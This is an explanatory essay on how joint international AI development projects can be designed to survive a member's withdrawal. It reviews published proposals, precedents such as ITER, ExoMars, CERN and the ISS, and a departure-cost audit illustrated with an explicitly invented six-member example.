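# Designing joint international AI projects to withstand member withdrawal

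## What a joint AI project is and how a member can leave it

In a joint international AI project, several states together fund, own and govern the development of advanced AI systems. The idea draws on older partnerships between governments, such as CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva; ITER, the experimental fusion reactor in southern France; and Intelsat, the satellite organisation that a small group of states set up in 1964. Supporters usually argue that frontier models (AI systems at or near the best anyone has built) cost more than most states can pay alone, and that a system under shared control is harder for one government to abuse.

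Sharing also makes a joint project fragile. A member may leave, stop paying, fall under sanctions or turn hostile, and it may hold data centres, chips, staff or secrets that the others cannot quickly replace. The designer has to settle beforehand what each member supplies, what it could take away if it left and what it would still owe.

### Money, hardware, weights and know-how

A model learns during training, when thousands of specialised chips process enormous amounts of text and other data for weeks or months. Training is expensive, and the cost is rising. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) projected that the cost of the most expensive single training run would rise from about $0.5 billion in 2025 to $6.6 billion in 2028, and that of the leading cluster of chips from $3 billion to $20.6 billion. It warns that the method behind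 these figures has serious limitations, and notes that the head of the AI company Anthropic expected runs costing $5–10 billion as early as 2026. *Building CERN for AI* (Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues, 2025) estimated that a European laboratory would need €30–35 billion over its first three years, including about €25 billion for data centres.

Most of a joint AI project's money is spent on computing hardware. The hardware sits in the territory of a member, called a host state, where it uses that state's electricity and is within reach of its police and courts. It is also scarce. Abecassis and colleagues estimate the American share of the world's AI computing capacity at about 75 per cent, China's at 15 per cent and the European Union's at 5 per cent. American companies sell much of the advanced hardware, and the US government controls its export.

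Training produces a file of numbers called the model weights. Anyone with a copy and enough chips can run the model without the consent or help of the people who trained it. Copying the file costs almost nothing compared with producing it.

Know-how is the knowledge of how to build and train models, including which data to use, how to keep thousands of chips working in step, and what to do when a training run goes wrong. Some of it exists as code and documents, but the rest is tacit knowledge, which people learn by practice and find hard to write down. Abecassis and colleagues point out that frontier developers protect know-how mainly through trade secrets rather than patents. This matters when a member leaves, because people who know a secret take that knowledge with them, while a patent stays with its owner. More hopefully, the same memo reports that 87 of the 100 most-cited machine-learning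 researchers either come from or work in countries other than the United States and China. That count includes people who left those countries long ago, so it measures whom a project might try to recruit and is weak evidence of who would join.

### The proposed designs

In an early proposal from 2023, Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis called for a Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC), which would be the only institution in the world allowed to develop the most advanced AI.

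The later design with the most exact voting rules is "Intelsat for AGI", which the research organisation Forethought published in January 2026. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people can. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) lists nine founding states: the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The United States gets 52 per cent of the equity, and the other eight founders share 15 per cent. Another 10 per cent goes to countries "in good standing", including non-members that refrain from training frontier AI themselves. Later members, including companies, can buy the remaining 23 per cent in stages, but companies get no votes. The project owns the models and contracts one or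 more companies to build them. Half of its computing capacity is in the United States.

Members vote in proportion to their equity. Ordinary questions need a simple majority, so the United States can settle them alone. Major decisions, such as deploying a model, releasing its weights or amending the treaty, need two-thirds of the votes. The main proposal also requires the agreement of two-thirds of the founders, which means six of the nine, but the draft treaty in the appendix leaves that condition out. If every share carries a vote, the United States needs 14.7 more percentage points to reach two-thirds, and the other founders together hold just enough. However, the draft does not specify how to count voteless shares. If companies buy the whole 23 per cent and their voteless shares are not counted, the United States has 52/77 of the votes, or 67.5 per cent, and can pass major decisions by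 itself. Without the founders' consent rule, the check on the largest member may therefore depend on who buys the shares. Forethought presents the whole note as work in progress and expects many of its specifics to be wrong.

Abecassis and colleagues start from the opposite political premise and propose a partnership that excludes both superpowers. Its members would be what they call AI bridge powers, countries with real talent, data and computing capacity but too little of each to keep up alone. Members would contribute calibrated amounts of money, hardware, data or people and receive access and licensing rights in proportion. A few core facilities would hold the critical mass of researchers. The memo leaves the voting formula to the partnership's founders, who would also decide whether to license the models, run them centrally or release them openly. The plan relies on continued access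 to chips that American companies sell, although the United States would not be a member, and this assumption matters a good deal for exits.

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposed a US-led partnership of governments and companies that US allies would join. It would begin with a pilot, increase investment depending on the results, absorb the remaining frontier projects and finally seek agreements with adversaries. The main incentive to join would be access to advanced chips. Starting small is useful given the risk of withdrawal, because members would learn how far they can rely on one another before committing much money.

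Petropoulos and colleagues at the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, give the fullest institutional plan among several versions of a European "CERN for AI". The founders would be EU and other European Economic Area states together with trusted partners such as the United Kingdom, Switzerland and Canada. Each member would send one political representative to a board, where votes could depend partly on investment and major decisions would need a weighted supermajority. The European Commission might hold a tie-breaking seat. Expansion and other strategic changes could require supermajorities of both the founders and all full members, at thresholds the founders would negotiate. Partial members would pay less and see only less sensitive work. The plan's preferred legal form is a Joint Undertaking, a type of EU body that can take public and private money and admit states from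 outside the Union.

### What exists in late 2026

Little of what governments signed on AI in 2026 commits them to building a model together. According to AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026), 29 countries founded the World AI Cooperation Organisation in July, which China promotes as a body for cooperation and governance. News' *US, 9 partners sign agreement to secure AI supply chains* (2026) reported that the United States and nine partners signed a declaration on securing AI supply chains on 15 November and agreed to form working groups. Earlier that autumn, twenty countries and the EU had called for controls on frontier models, in a statement that Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) described as "just a call to action".

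Europe has gone further towards joint development. Nineteen EU states designed a common AI project under German coordination, according to Income Magazine's *Comisia Europeană salută elaborarea primului proiect important de interes european comun*. Eleven of those governments fund it through state aid to the participants, an arrangement that falls short of a common budget and a jointly owned model. CERN has also partnered with the French company Mistral to build a large model for physics, according to The Brussels Times' *EU initiative pushes AI tools for science but demands ethical research*, but that model is a scientific tool, and the partners are a laboratory and a company rather than governments.

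As of mid-November 2026, no state-run joint frontier project exists. The nearest thing is the European Future AI Lab, a public-private venture, and the rest are proposals. In February 2026 *Capability club*, a commentary from the European Council on Foreign Relations, still treated the "CERN for AI" as a longstanding proposal. European countries have since agreed to set up the joint lab for frontier models with initial funding of over €1 billion, according to Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab*. That is roughly a thirtieth of what Petropoulos and colleagues thought necessary. The countries expect the lab to start work in the second quarter of 2027.

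Some organisations have already trained models together across borders, outside government control. Project Tapestry is an initiative of the AI Alliance, a non-profit coalition of more than 200 organisations. By 1 September 2026, four sites in India, Australia and the United States had trained and tuned shared models in two proofs of concept, according to the AI Alliance's *Project Tapestry*. Each site trained on its own data and sent only weights to the others, which merged them into their own copies. The Indian participant, BharatGen, has state backing, as the Department of Science and Technology's *Launch of BharatGen* shows, but no treaty binds the participants.

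The results were mixed. Halving the number of merges while keeping the total amount of training constant made the result about a third worse. The Indian site had more computing and network capacity than the Australian one, finished training on its data first and took in only a couple of its partner's updates. Training on culturally specific data changed how a model answered surveys about values but did not significantly change its behaviour in open-ended use. Most relevant to withdrawal, when one site dropped off the network, the others carried on from the latest update they had. However, this was a small trial, and a lost connection is a much easier problem than losing a paying member for good. The AI Alliance plans a first base model, a small one trained from scratch, for the end of 2026. It plans a frontier-scale effort from summer 2027 at the earliest, if it can find the computing capacity,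 data and capital.

### How an AI project differs from an accelerator or a reactor

The proposals draw on CERN, ITER and Intelsat, which are useful precedents for budgets and voting but less useful for departures. A state that leaves CERN loses access to the collider, but a state that leaves an AI project may take home a copy of the project's main product, the trained model, on a few storage drives. Both the state and the project could then run the model, and the remaining members may never know for certain whether the state took a copy.

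The product also becomes outdated quickly. Abecassis and colleagues put the gap between the best closed models and models that anyone can download at about three months for certain capabilities, but elsewhere in the same memo they put it at more than six months. Either figure implies that a model stays exclusive for only months. This limits the damage from a copied file if the remaining members can still train a successor after the departure. The short lead also makes delays more harmful. CERN's members commit to at least seven years of funding before they may withdraw, a rule that Petropoulos and colleagues cite as an inspiration. They also say that AI chips last about four years on average, so a seven-year pledge would outlast the first generation of hardware and many generations of models.

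The joint product also has military uses, so a member that leaves on bad terms could use it against its former partners. Abecassis and colleagues count stronger military capabilities among the benefits of membership, and Forethought imagines states threatening cyberattacks or even strikes on data centres if the United States pursued AGI alone. Nuclear technology raises the same worry. Belfield makes a fair case that AI chips resemble nuclear goods, because they are physical, expensive and easy to count, and many steps of their supply chain depend on only one to three companies. The comparison does not extend to model weights, since an inspector can count fuel rods but cannot establish that a government has kept no copy of a file.

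A project could avoid the copying problem by publishing its models, because a departing member would then take nothing that wasn't already public. Tapestry intends to do this with its base model. Abecassis and colleagues doubt that this option will last, because they expect national security agencies to press for an end to publication as open models approach the capabilities that worry those agencies.

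### Five kinds of departure

In an orderly withdrawal, a member gives notice, meets its remaining obligations and leaves on a known date. Everyone can plan for it, and most treaty withdrawal clauses are written for this case.

In non-payment, a member stops sending money or equipment but keeps its seat and its votes, and may keep its access to the models. The cause may be a real budget crisis, or it may be hold-up, which means using the others' dependence on one's contribution to extract better terms. No formal act marks when the member has in effect left, so the others can lose months arguing over whether it has.

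Suspension is a temporary loss of rights imposed by the other members, and expulsion is permanent removal by them. Petropoulos and colleagues want both in the rules from the beginning. Their sanctions start with a pause in voting rights, then restrict access to sensitive technology, and end with expulsion. Expulsion is for serious breaches, such as passing technology to outsiders without authorisation or deliberately obstructing the project. Such penalties work only against members that the others can outvote. In the Forethought scheme, enforcement counts as a major decision, so the United States, with 52 per cent of the votes, could veto any measure against itself. Any system that weights votes by investment has this problem to some degree, because the member whose misconduct would do the most harm is likely to have the most votes.

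A member may also want to stay and pay but be legally unable to. Its own parliament or courts may block the payment, or another state may refuse an export licence, the government permission required to send controlled goods, software or technology abroad. That state may be outside the project. The United States, for example, could cut a member of the bridge-power partnership off from new chips without being part of the partnership itself. Penalties for bad faith don't help in these cases because the member has not acted in bad faith, and the project still loses the contribution.

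The draft treaty in Forethought's appendix provides for none of the five. As of June 2026, it had no article on withdrawal, suspension or expulsion, though it did let members refuse to admit a state. A state that left would presumably become a non-member. Under the draft, a non-member that trains a model with more than 10<sup>27</sup> arithmetic operations without permission, or attacks a member, loses its good standing and therefore all AI-related trade with the project's members. This amounts to a penalty for leaving and competing, but the draft doesn't specify whether the leaver keeps its equity, its staff's knowledge or the data centres on its soil. The penalty might be severe for a small member. Applying it to the United States would cut the remaining members off from the companies that sell them chips, when half of their computing capacity is already on American territory.

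## Working out what each member's departure would cost

A designer cannot write sensible exit terms without knowing what each departure would take away. Some evidence comes from joint science projects that lost a member and carried on. Spain left CERN at the end of 1968. The United States left ITER in 1998, while the partners were still designing the reactor. ExoMars, a European Space Agency (ESA) programme to search for signs of past life on Mars, lost NASA in 2012 and the Russian space agency, Roscosmos, in 2022, when ESA ended their partnership over the invasion of Ukraine.

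### What four departures did to those who stayed

The ITER entries in the table below come mainly from *Project Genesis and Evolution* (Spears, Casci and colleagues, 2026), a chapter of ITER's own engineering handbook. ESA's *FAQ* (2024) covers the break with Russia, and BBC News' *UK-built Mars rover saved from museum retirement* gives the likely cost. The dates for NASA come from Punto Informatico's *Rover Rosalind Franklin* and *Exomars / Rosalind Franklin*, a page by the French space agency, CNES. The Spanish entries come from *Fifty Years of the IMFP and HEP in Spain (1973-2023)* (Aguilar-Benitez, 2023), a talk by a physicist who lived through the exit. A dash means that these sources give no firm figure.

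| Departure | What the project lost | Delay | Added cost | Replacement | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States from ITER, 1998 | One of four partners, with about 20% of the design work over the whole design phase | Three-year extension, already likely before the exit | — (a redesign halved the direct cost) | The other three carried on with a smaller reactor | Joined the construction talks in February 2003 |
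| Russia from ExoMars, 2022 | Rocket, landing platform, braking engines, heaters and two rover instruments | Six years, from September 2022 to October 2028 | About €700 million | A new European lander, with NASA supplying the launch, engine parts and heaters | None |
| NASA from ExoMars, 2012 | A partner since 2009 | — | — | Russia, which launched the first mission in 2016 | Rejoined in 2023 |
| Spain from CERN, end of 1968 | 4.2% of the budget at the full rate | — | Up to 4.4% more for each other member | None needed | January 1983, on reduced fees for six years |

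A member's share of the budget is a poor guide to how much damage its departure would do. CERN could absorb the loss of Spain's dues, since the other members needed to pay at most 4.4 per cent more each. Russia's parts for ExoMars were much harder to do without. *Europe's life-hunting Mars rover unlikely to launch before 2028* puts the cost of the whole rover mission, had it flown in 2022, at €1.3 billion, and replacing the Russian parts cost more than half that amount. A new lander needed at least three to four years, and good launch dates for Mars come only every two years. To be ready for 2028, ESA also gave up the scientific instruments on the landing platform.

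The stage of the work also mattered. When the United States left ITER, construction of the reactor had not started. The partners closed the project's San Diego office, with the loss of about 60 staff according to Times Higher Education, and moved its other functions to Germany and Japan. Years earlier, each of the four partners had wanted to be able to continue alone if others dropped out, so they had made an intellectual property agreement a priority. ExoMars had no such room to adjust, because the spacecraft was about to leave for the launch site when the cooperation stopped.

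ITER's cheaper design and three-year extension don't measure the effect of the American exit. The United States had itself asked for a cheaper option in February 1998, before it left, and the extension had looked likely since the previous summer. The new design cut the estimated construction cost from $5.8 billion to $3.2 billion in 1989 dollars, according to Physics Today's *Remaining ITER Partners Settle on an Outline Design* (2000), and the reactor's main radius from 8.1 to 6.2 metres. In return the partners gave up the goal of ignition, the point at which the fusion reaction keeps itself hot, and aimed instead for ten times as much fusion power as heating power. The Congressional Research Service's *ITER* lists two later cost increases of $5.2 billion each and puts full operation in 2039.

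Spain and the United States both asked for relief before leaving, and both left despite concessions. CERN had reduced Spain's fees from 1964 onwards. In 1968 Spain asked to pay half for five years and gave notice in case the answer was no. The ITER partners accepted the cheaper objectives in July 1998 and lost the United States within months. A request for a discount is therefore best treated as an early warning. Formal notice may come too late to be useful. CERN's *Spain quits* records that Spain confirmed its withdrawal in June 1969, five months after it took effect.

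A replacement partner can also leave. NASA left ExoMars because of its own budget, Russia replaced it, and NASA later replaced Russia. *Un Falcon Heavy lanzará el rover europeo Rosalind Franklin hacia Marte* (Wicho, 2026) reports that the Trump administration tried to drop the new agreement too in 2025, before NASA signed the launch contract in 2026. The first American braking engines had reached ESA by that June, according to Lenta.ru's *США поставили Европе тормозные двигатели для миссии ExoMars* (2026). A member that returns may also pay late, as Spain did in 1992–93 and 2011–12 after rejoining CERN.

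All of these projects survived, so they probably make departures look less harmful than they are. A project that collapses after losing a member has no remaining members to report how the loss affected them.

### The audit procedure

A departure audit is an inventory of what each member supplies, with an estimate of what would happen if each supply stopped. Each entry should cover something that could be lost on its own. "Computing" is too broad, because a host state might leave the machines running but refuse the licence for spare parts. ESA would have missed a serious problem if it had assessed "Russian hardware" as a single item.

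For each entry, the auditor asks whether the departing member could take it back, keep a copy, or block its use, and whether the remaining members could replace it. The answer about replacement should include how many months it would take and its price. Sorting the entries into six classes then helps, because entries in the same class tend to fail in the same way.

Cash is the easiest contribution to replace, because any other member's money will do as well. Hardware is harder. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) lists design, fabrication and the most advanced lithography (printing circuits on silicon with light) among the steps in chip-making that a few firms dominate. A departing member that controls one of those steps has strong leverage over the remaining members. A site, meaning a data centre with its land and power supply,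 cannot be moved, so a host state that leaves keeps the building and whatever is inside it.

Copyable files include model weights, code and training data. The remaining members can still use these files after a departing member takes a copy, so the replacement price is zero. They do lose exclusivity, which the auditor should record as months of lead lost.

When a member withdraws, its own country may lose know-how, as well as the project. When Spain quit CERN, three members of the particle physics group at Madrid's nuclear research centre left, and some of its doctoral students who were abroad stayed there. The last class is legal permissions, which include export licences, rights to use data and permits to run a site. They cost a government almost nothing to grant, but the project may be unable to buy a substitute.

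The months need one correction. A project can often run for a while without a contribution, on stocks, spare parts or cash in hand. The delay from losing one entry is therefore

*delay = months to replace it − months the project can run without it*,

or zero if the result is negative. If the remaining members can work on all the replacements at once, the project waits only for the slowest. The cost of a departure is then

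*cost = unpaid contributions + price of replacements + (longest delay × cost of a month's delay)*.

The cost of replacing a member's contribution should be based on what the new supplier would charge. ITER's central team collected industrial estimates for each package of work, mainly so that the partners could divide the work fairly. Spears and colleagues note that an estimate might not hold if a different partner did the job, and Japan reported that the whole reactor would cost more if it were built there. The estimate also should not come from the departing member. A state bargaining for votes has a reason to exaggerate how hard it is to replace, while a state that wants to reassure its partners has a reason to understate it.

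### The worked project

The numerical examples from here on use one invented project with six members and a budget of $100 billion over five years, or $20 billion a year.

| Member | Share of the budget | Payment per year | Computing hosted | Other contributions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | $8 billion | 50% | Chips and their export licences |
| B | 20% | $4 billion | 30% | Legal seat |
| C | 15% | $3 billion | 20% | None |
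| D | 10% | $2 billion | None | Essential chip-factory equipment |
| E | 10% | $2 billion | None | Safety testing |
| F | 5% | $1 billion | None | Data and researchers |

A's position resembles that of the United States. D is a smaller state whose companies make machines that few others can make, and the factories that produce A's chips depend on those machines. Before the project uses a model, E's specialists test it for dangerous abilities and for ways around its safeguards.

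Suppose that a member leaves at the end of the second year, when the project has spent $40 billion and has $60 billion left to spend over the next 36 months, and that each month's delay to the next major model costs $0.5 billion because salaries and leases continue and the chips age. All the numbers in the next table are invented to show the method and are not forecasts.

| Leaver | Contribution | Class | What the leaver can do | Months the project can run without it | Months to replace | Price ($ billion) |
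|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Remaining dues | Cash | Stop paying | 6 | 6 | 24 |
| A | Half of the computing | Hardware and sites | Take it back | 0 | 24, if chips are available | 15 |
| A | Export licences for chips | Legal permission | Block new chips | 12 | 48, from a new supplier | 20 |
| A | Model weights and code | Copyable files | Keep a copy | No loss of use | Not applicable | Lost lead |
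| D | Remaining dues | Cash | Stop paying | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| D | Machines, parts and servicing | Hardware | Block supply to the chip factories | 18 | 36 | 8 |
| E | Remaining dues | Cash | Stop paying | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| E | Safety testing | Know-how | Recall its specialists | 2 | 14 | 1 |
| E | Records of the models' weaknesses | Copyable files | Keep a copy | No loss of use | Not applicable | Security risk |

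D's departure delays the project by 18 months (36 minus 18), which costs $9 billion. With $6 billion in unpaid dues and $8 billion for new equipment, the total is $23 billion. E's departure delays the project by 12 months and costs $13 billion in total. D and E pay the same dues, so counting only dues would have made the two departures look equally costly.

The time the remaining members would have to prepare also depends on who leaves. If D left, the factories could keep working for a year and a half with the machines and parts they have, which would give the others time to look for a substitute. Testing would stop within two months of E's departure, and the remaining members would then have to choose between holding back a finished model and using one that nobody had properly tested.

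### How an audit goes wrong

An auditor who looks at A's money and buildings but forgets the licences gets a reassuring total of $51 billion, less than the project still had to spend. The other members must find $24 billion in dues and $15 billion for new computing, and the 24-month delay costs another $12 billion.

The new data centres need chips, however, and A decides who may buy them. If A refuses, the data centres stand empty until another supplier is ready, which takes 48 months and $20 billion. The delay now costs $24 billion, which raises the total to $83 billion, and it lasts longer than the 36 months the project had left. At that price, the remaining members might do better to close the project or pay A to keep the licences in force. A can work this out too, and it could threaten to leave in order to hold up the other members for better terms, long before it intends to go.

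ExoMars had a smaller version of this problem. Russia had supplied heaters that use decaying plutonium to keep the rover warm, and SpaceNews reported that Europe had no replacement. Using American heaters would probably mean launching from the United States as well, so a minor component helped determine which country's rockets ESA could use.

Members can also leave together, because a war or a round of sanctions can lead several governments to withdraw in the same week. Assuming that they leave one at a time is the other common mistake. In March 2022 ESA's council voted unanimously to suspend the ExoMars rover mission, which lost its rocket, lander, engines and heaters through that one decision. *ExoMars suspended* (ESA, 2022) declared the agency fully aligned with its member states' sanctions on Russia.

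In the worked project, suppose that D is A's ally and follows it out. The remaining members planned to replace A's chips with chips from new factories, but those factories need D's machines. If nobody can equip the factories until a substitute for D is ready, the delays of 36 and 48 months add up to seven years. The joint departure would cost $115 billion, compared with $106 billion for the two separate departures combined. Other pairs would cost less together than separately. If D and E left together, the others could look for machines and testers at the same time, and the cost would be $30 billion instead of $36 billion.

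One member's departure can also make another's more likely. If A and D each had a 10 per cent chance of leaving within five years, the chance of losing both would be 1 per cent if their decisions were unrelated, but 5 per cent if D followed A half of the time. Six members make only 15 pairs, so the auditor can check them all, and should add any larger group that shares an alliance or a supplier. Each planned replacement needs the same check, given how often the partners in ExoMars changed.

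### What carries over to AI

There is more reason to look beyond budget shares in AI than in the older projects, because chip production depends on so few firms and governments already control chip exports. Domestic politics will also matter, as it did in those projects. AIP's *Abraham Announces U.S. Will Rejoin ITER* (2003) attributes the American withdrawal in 1998 to worries about cost and management. According to Physics Today's *Plans for Spain to rejoin CERN* (1982), Spain said it could not afford its share of a budget that was growing to pay for a new accelerator. An AI budget that grows with every generation of models will put parliaments under the same pressure, whatever the project's military value.

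The lesson about timing also applies to AI projects, but over a shorter cycle. Between training runs, a project can still change its plans, as ITER could in 1998. If a member leaves during a run and takes half of the machines, the remaining members are closer to ESA's position in 2022.

A delay would harm an AI project more than it harmed ESA's Mars rover. ESA put the rover in storage and maintains that its technology will still be relevant in 2028, because no other planned mission will drill two metres into Mars. An AI project that waited would lose its lead when rivals catch up within months. Competition also makes a cheaper redesign less useful. The smaller ITER was still worth building because nobody else had a comparable reactor, but a smaller AI model may be worth little if companies outside the project already sell a better one.

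Earlier withdrawals were easier to recover from because the projects were open. After they split over Ukraine, ESA and Roscosmos agreed to return each other's hardware, and ESA could plan to reuse its own computer, radar and parachutes. Copied files cannot be returned so cleanly. Scientists also stayed in touch. Eight members of the US fusion programme sat on the group that unanimously endorsed going ahead with ITER in January 1999, and a CERN team helped the remaining physicists in Madrid to keep working. A secret project would have to cut such contacts on the day a member left, when the remaining members would most need to ask how something worked.

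ITER's best protection was to share knowledge so widely that any partner could continue alone, but in an AI project this could do harm, because it equips the member that leaves as well as it protects those that stay. This mattered little in fusion, where an American reactor would not have threatened Europe. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, expect that advanced AI could give one state a decisive military advantage. If they are even partly right, the audit needs another column for what the departing member could do with what it keeps. In the worked project, A would leave with the weights, half of the computing and a supply of new chips. It could carry on better than the five remaining members, and success might make leaving more attractive to it.

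The hardest figure to estimate is how many months it would take to replace a member's contribution. Barnett and Scher's open research questions include how long a state would need to make its own AI chips, build a data centre or reach a given level of capability. An auditor should therefore enter a range. If replacing A's chips took 36 to 72 months, its departure would cost $77 billion to $95 billion. Even at 36 months, the new chips would arrive only as the project's five years ran out.

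## Deciding which contributions may depend on one member

The audit identifies the contributions that the project could not quickly replace. For each one, the designer must decide whether to leave it with a single member or pay for an alternative. Designers can easily assume that an indispensable member is a safe partner because it is so deeply involved, or that it can demand whatever it likes.

Which view is right depends on who would lose if the supplier left. A supplier has a reason to stay if it would lose by leaving, and it has power over the other members if they would lose. A sole-source contribution is an input that only one member supplies and that the others cannot replace quickly. Its withdrawal would always cause the other members a large loss, but the supplier's own loss could be anything from nothing to ruinous.

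| | The others would lose little | The others would lose much |
|---|---|---|
| **The supplier would lose little** | Little holds the parties together, but a departure does little harm | The supplier can hold up the others |
| **The supplier would lose much** | The others can put pressure on the supplier | Both sides have a strong reason to continue |

### Hostages that make a promise credible

In *Credible Commitments* (1983), the economist Oliver Williamson explained how a party can deliberately bind itself to a promise by offering a hostage, which is something of value that it forfeits if it breaks the promise. He set out the mathematics again in *The Economic Institutions of Capitalism* (1985).

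A factory must spend 15 on tools that are useless for any other customer, and then 20 to make the product. By the delivery date the product may be worth anything from 0 to 100 to the buyer, with every value equally likely, and the buyer may cancel. If cancelling is free, the factory has to recover the cost of its tools from the orders that survive. The lowest price *p* at which it breaks even satisfies

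*(1 − p/100) × (p − 20) = 15*,

which gives a price of 50. The buyer then cancels half of the time, even when the product is worth 40 to it and would cost only 20 to make.

Suppose the buyer forfeits a deposit of 15 to the factory if it cancels. The factory then recovers the cost of its tools whether or not the buyer cancels, and can charge 35. The buyer cancels only when the product is worth less than 20, which is when it is not worth making. The buyer's average gain rises from 12.5 to 17, so it has a selfish reason to offer the deposit. A member of an AI project could likewise offer a hostage in return for more votes or earlier access to models.

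In *Commitments by Hostage Posting*, Raub (2009) models a party tempted to abuse another's trust, and shows that a hostage binds that party only if it would lose more by forfeiting the hostage than it would gain from the abuse. He distinguishes this binding effect from two others: a hostage may compensate the injured party, and a party's willingness to post one may show that it is reliable.

The hostage's value to its holder also matters. A holder that values the hostage may invent a breach to keep it, so Williamson remarks that a king who loves two daughters equally should hand over the ugly one. But a hostage that is worthless to the holder does not compensate it for a breach, and in the factory example the price falls all the way to 35 only because the factory can keep the deposit. Contracts are also incomplete, so the parties may disagree about whether a breach has occurred. Williamson's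 remedies include arbitration and having each side make investments that are useful only within the relationship.

Hostages also fail as security when the holder misjudges them. In *The Hostage Problem*, Friedman describes how King Stephen of England took the young son of a rebel, John Marshal, as security for the surrender of a castle. John prepared for a siege instead, and replied to the king's threats that he could have more sons. Stephen could not bring himself to kill the boy. He had overestimated how much the hostage was worth to John, and had made a threat he would not carry out.

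### States that control a hub

Williamson's parties choose what to put at risk, whereas Farrell and Newman's *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019) describes states that gain power from networks without putting anything up. Economic networks tend to develop hubs, which have far more connections than other points. A state with legal authority over a hub can collect information from what passes through it or cut others off. Farrell and Newman call these the panopticon effect and the chokepoint effect. Drezner's *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence* (2020) defines the result as a bargaining advantage over others in the network.

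A state that controls the hub can use that control only if it has domestic institutions that can compel the firms running it. In Farrell and Newman's financial messaging case, the United States and its allies could both gather information and cut others off, as long as they agreed. In their internet communications case, the United States could gather information on its own, but it had no institutions that would let it demand that another state be excluded.

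The article disagrees with Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye, who argued that such networks create dependence in both directions and become less lopsided over time. The designer faces this question separately for each contribution. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation*, a broad 2026 survey, notes that the United States is strong in chip design and software but relies heavily on Asian factories. The survey also explains that a chokepoint's power changes because it depends not just on market share but also on the cost of switching, existing stocks, and the time needed to approve a new supplier or build new capacity. A project can improve most of these by spending money in advance.

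### Why the space station partnership held

The International Space Station is the best example of two partners that each supply something essential. According to NASA's *The International Space Station*, Russia provides the propulsion that raises the station's orbit, avoids debris and steadies it while spacecraft dock. The United States provides the gyroscopes that control its orientation from day to day, solar arrays that send power to the Russian segment, and the satellites that carry most communications. Neither side's crew can run the other's segment without help on board, and the builders did not design the station to be taken apart.

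Russia threatened to leave the International Space Station more than once. In May 2014, after the United States imposed sanctions over Crimea, deputy prime minister Dmitry Rogozin said that Russia would not continue beyond 2020. Within a year, its space agency supported staying until 2024. In February 2022 Rogozin, by then head of that agency, raised the prospect of withdrawing and letting the 400-tonne station fall. That July, his successor announced that Russia would leave after 2024. Russia instead committed to staying until 2028, and in July 2026 it extended that commitment to 2030, as *Russia Agrees to ISS Operations, Seat-Swaps, Through 2030* (2026) reports.

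The ISS partnership probably survived because Russia would have lost its only place in orbit, as its own planned station has not flown. TASS's *ISS partners decide to extend station operations until 2030* (2026) reports that the first module is due to launch in 2028 and that the head of the Russian space agency wants to time the ISS's retirement to the new station's arrival. The ExoMars partnership did break up over the war in Ukraine, but Europe could put its rover in storage, which was not an option for a station with people on board. Still, this is one case, and prestige or habit may also have helped to keep the ISS partners together.

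The partners did build some substitutes. Northrop Grumman's Cygnus cargo ship can now raise the station's orbit a little, but NASA's 2024 account notes that it needs the Russian segment to control the station's orientation meanwhile, and that it carries too little propellant for long-term use. SpaceX added a cargo ship with extra engines in 2025. NASA had also planned an American propulsion module, but the original design ran late and over budget, and Wikipedia's *ISS Propulsion Module* records that NASA dropped a later version too.

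NASA gave SpaceX an $843 million contract for a special vehicle to guide the International Space Station's final descent. According to an older NASA description reposted by SciTechDaily, Russian systems were to do this job. *俄“进步”号飞船和美国USDV航天器将共同引导国际空间站降轨* (2026), from the Russian state news agency Sputnik, reports that two Russian cargo ships will still take part in the descent, which should begin in 2028 and last about two years.

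The United States' one-sided dependence on Russia for crew transport was costly. From 2011 to 2020 it had no crew vehicle of its own, so NASA paid Russia for seats and needed waivers from American sanctions law for some of the purchases. In 2022, after SpaceX's Crew Dragon had begun flying, NASA and Roscosmos agreed to exchange seats without payment.

Dependence kept the United States and Russia together on the ISS, but it did not make them work well together. The Moscow Times' *Russia and U.S. Agree to Extend ISS Operations Through 2030* (2026) describes a dispute that June over an air leak in the Russian segment, during which NASA told its astronauts to prepare for a possible evacuation. Five of the seven crew members sheltered in a Crew Dragon. The agencies still disagree about how serious the leaks are, and NASA cannot switch to another partner.

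### What Turkey lost over the F-35

Turkey was a partner in building the F-35 fighter, and its firms made more than 900 of the aircraft's parts. In July 2019 it began receiving S-400 air defence missiles from Russia. The United States feared that the system would expose the fighter's secrets and removed Turkey from the programme within days.

Ellen Lord, then the Pentagon's head of procurement, estimated that moving the work would cost $500–600 million. Turkey stood to lose more than $9 billion in expected work over the life of the programme, as well as the 100 aircraft it planned to buy. The Pentagon had started looking for other suppliers before the decision and first aimed to finish the move by March 2020. It later let Turkish firms complete their existing contracts, and said in 2020 that deliveries would continue until 2022.

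The number of parts Turkey made was a poor measure of its leverage, because other firms could make them and the remaining partners could keep buying from Turkey while those firms prepared. On these figures, Turkey's lost work alone was worth at least 15 times the cost of replacing Turkey as a supplier.

The prospect of that loss did not stop Turkey from accepting the missiles. Its government may have thought the threat of removal was a bluff, or it may have wanted the missiles more than the work. In Raub's terms, Turkey's leaders saw the hostage as smaller than the gain. A designer should therefore not assume that a large commercial loss will bind a government on a question of national security. The hostage still helped the other members, because they could remove Turkey without wrecking the programme.

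### How ITER divided the same component

ITER often had several members make the same component. Europe made ten of the large D-shaped magnet coils and Japan made nine. Korea and Europe shared the nine sectors of the vacuum vessel, the steel chamber around the fusion reaction, and six members produced superconducting cable for the coils. Members mainly wanted their own industries to learn the work, but the arrangement also created backup suppliers. When Europe fell behind on the vessel, Korea took over two of Europe's sectors.

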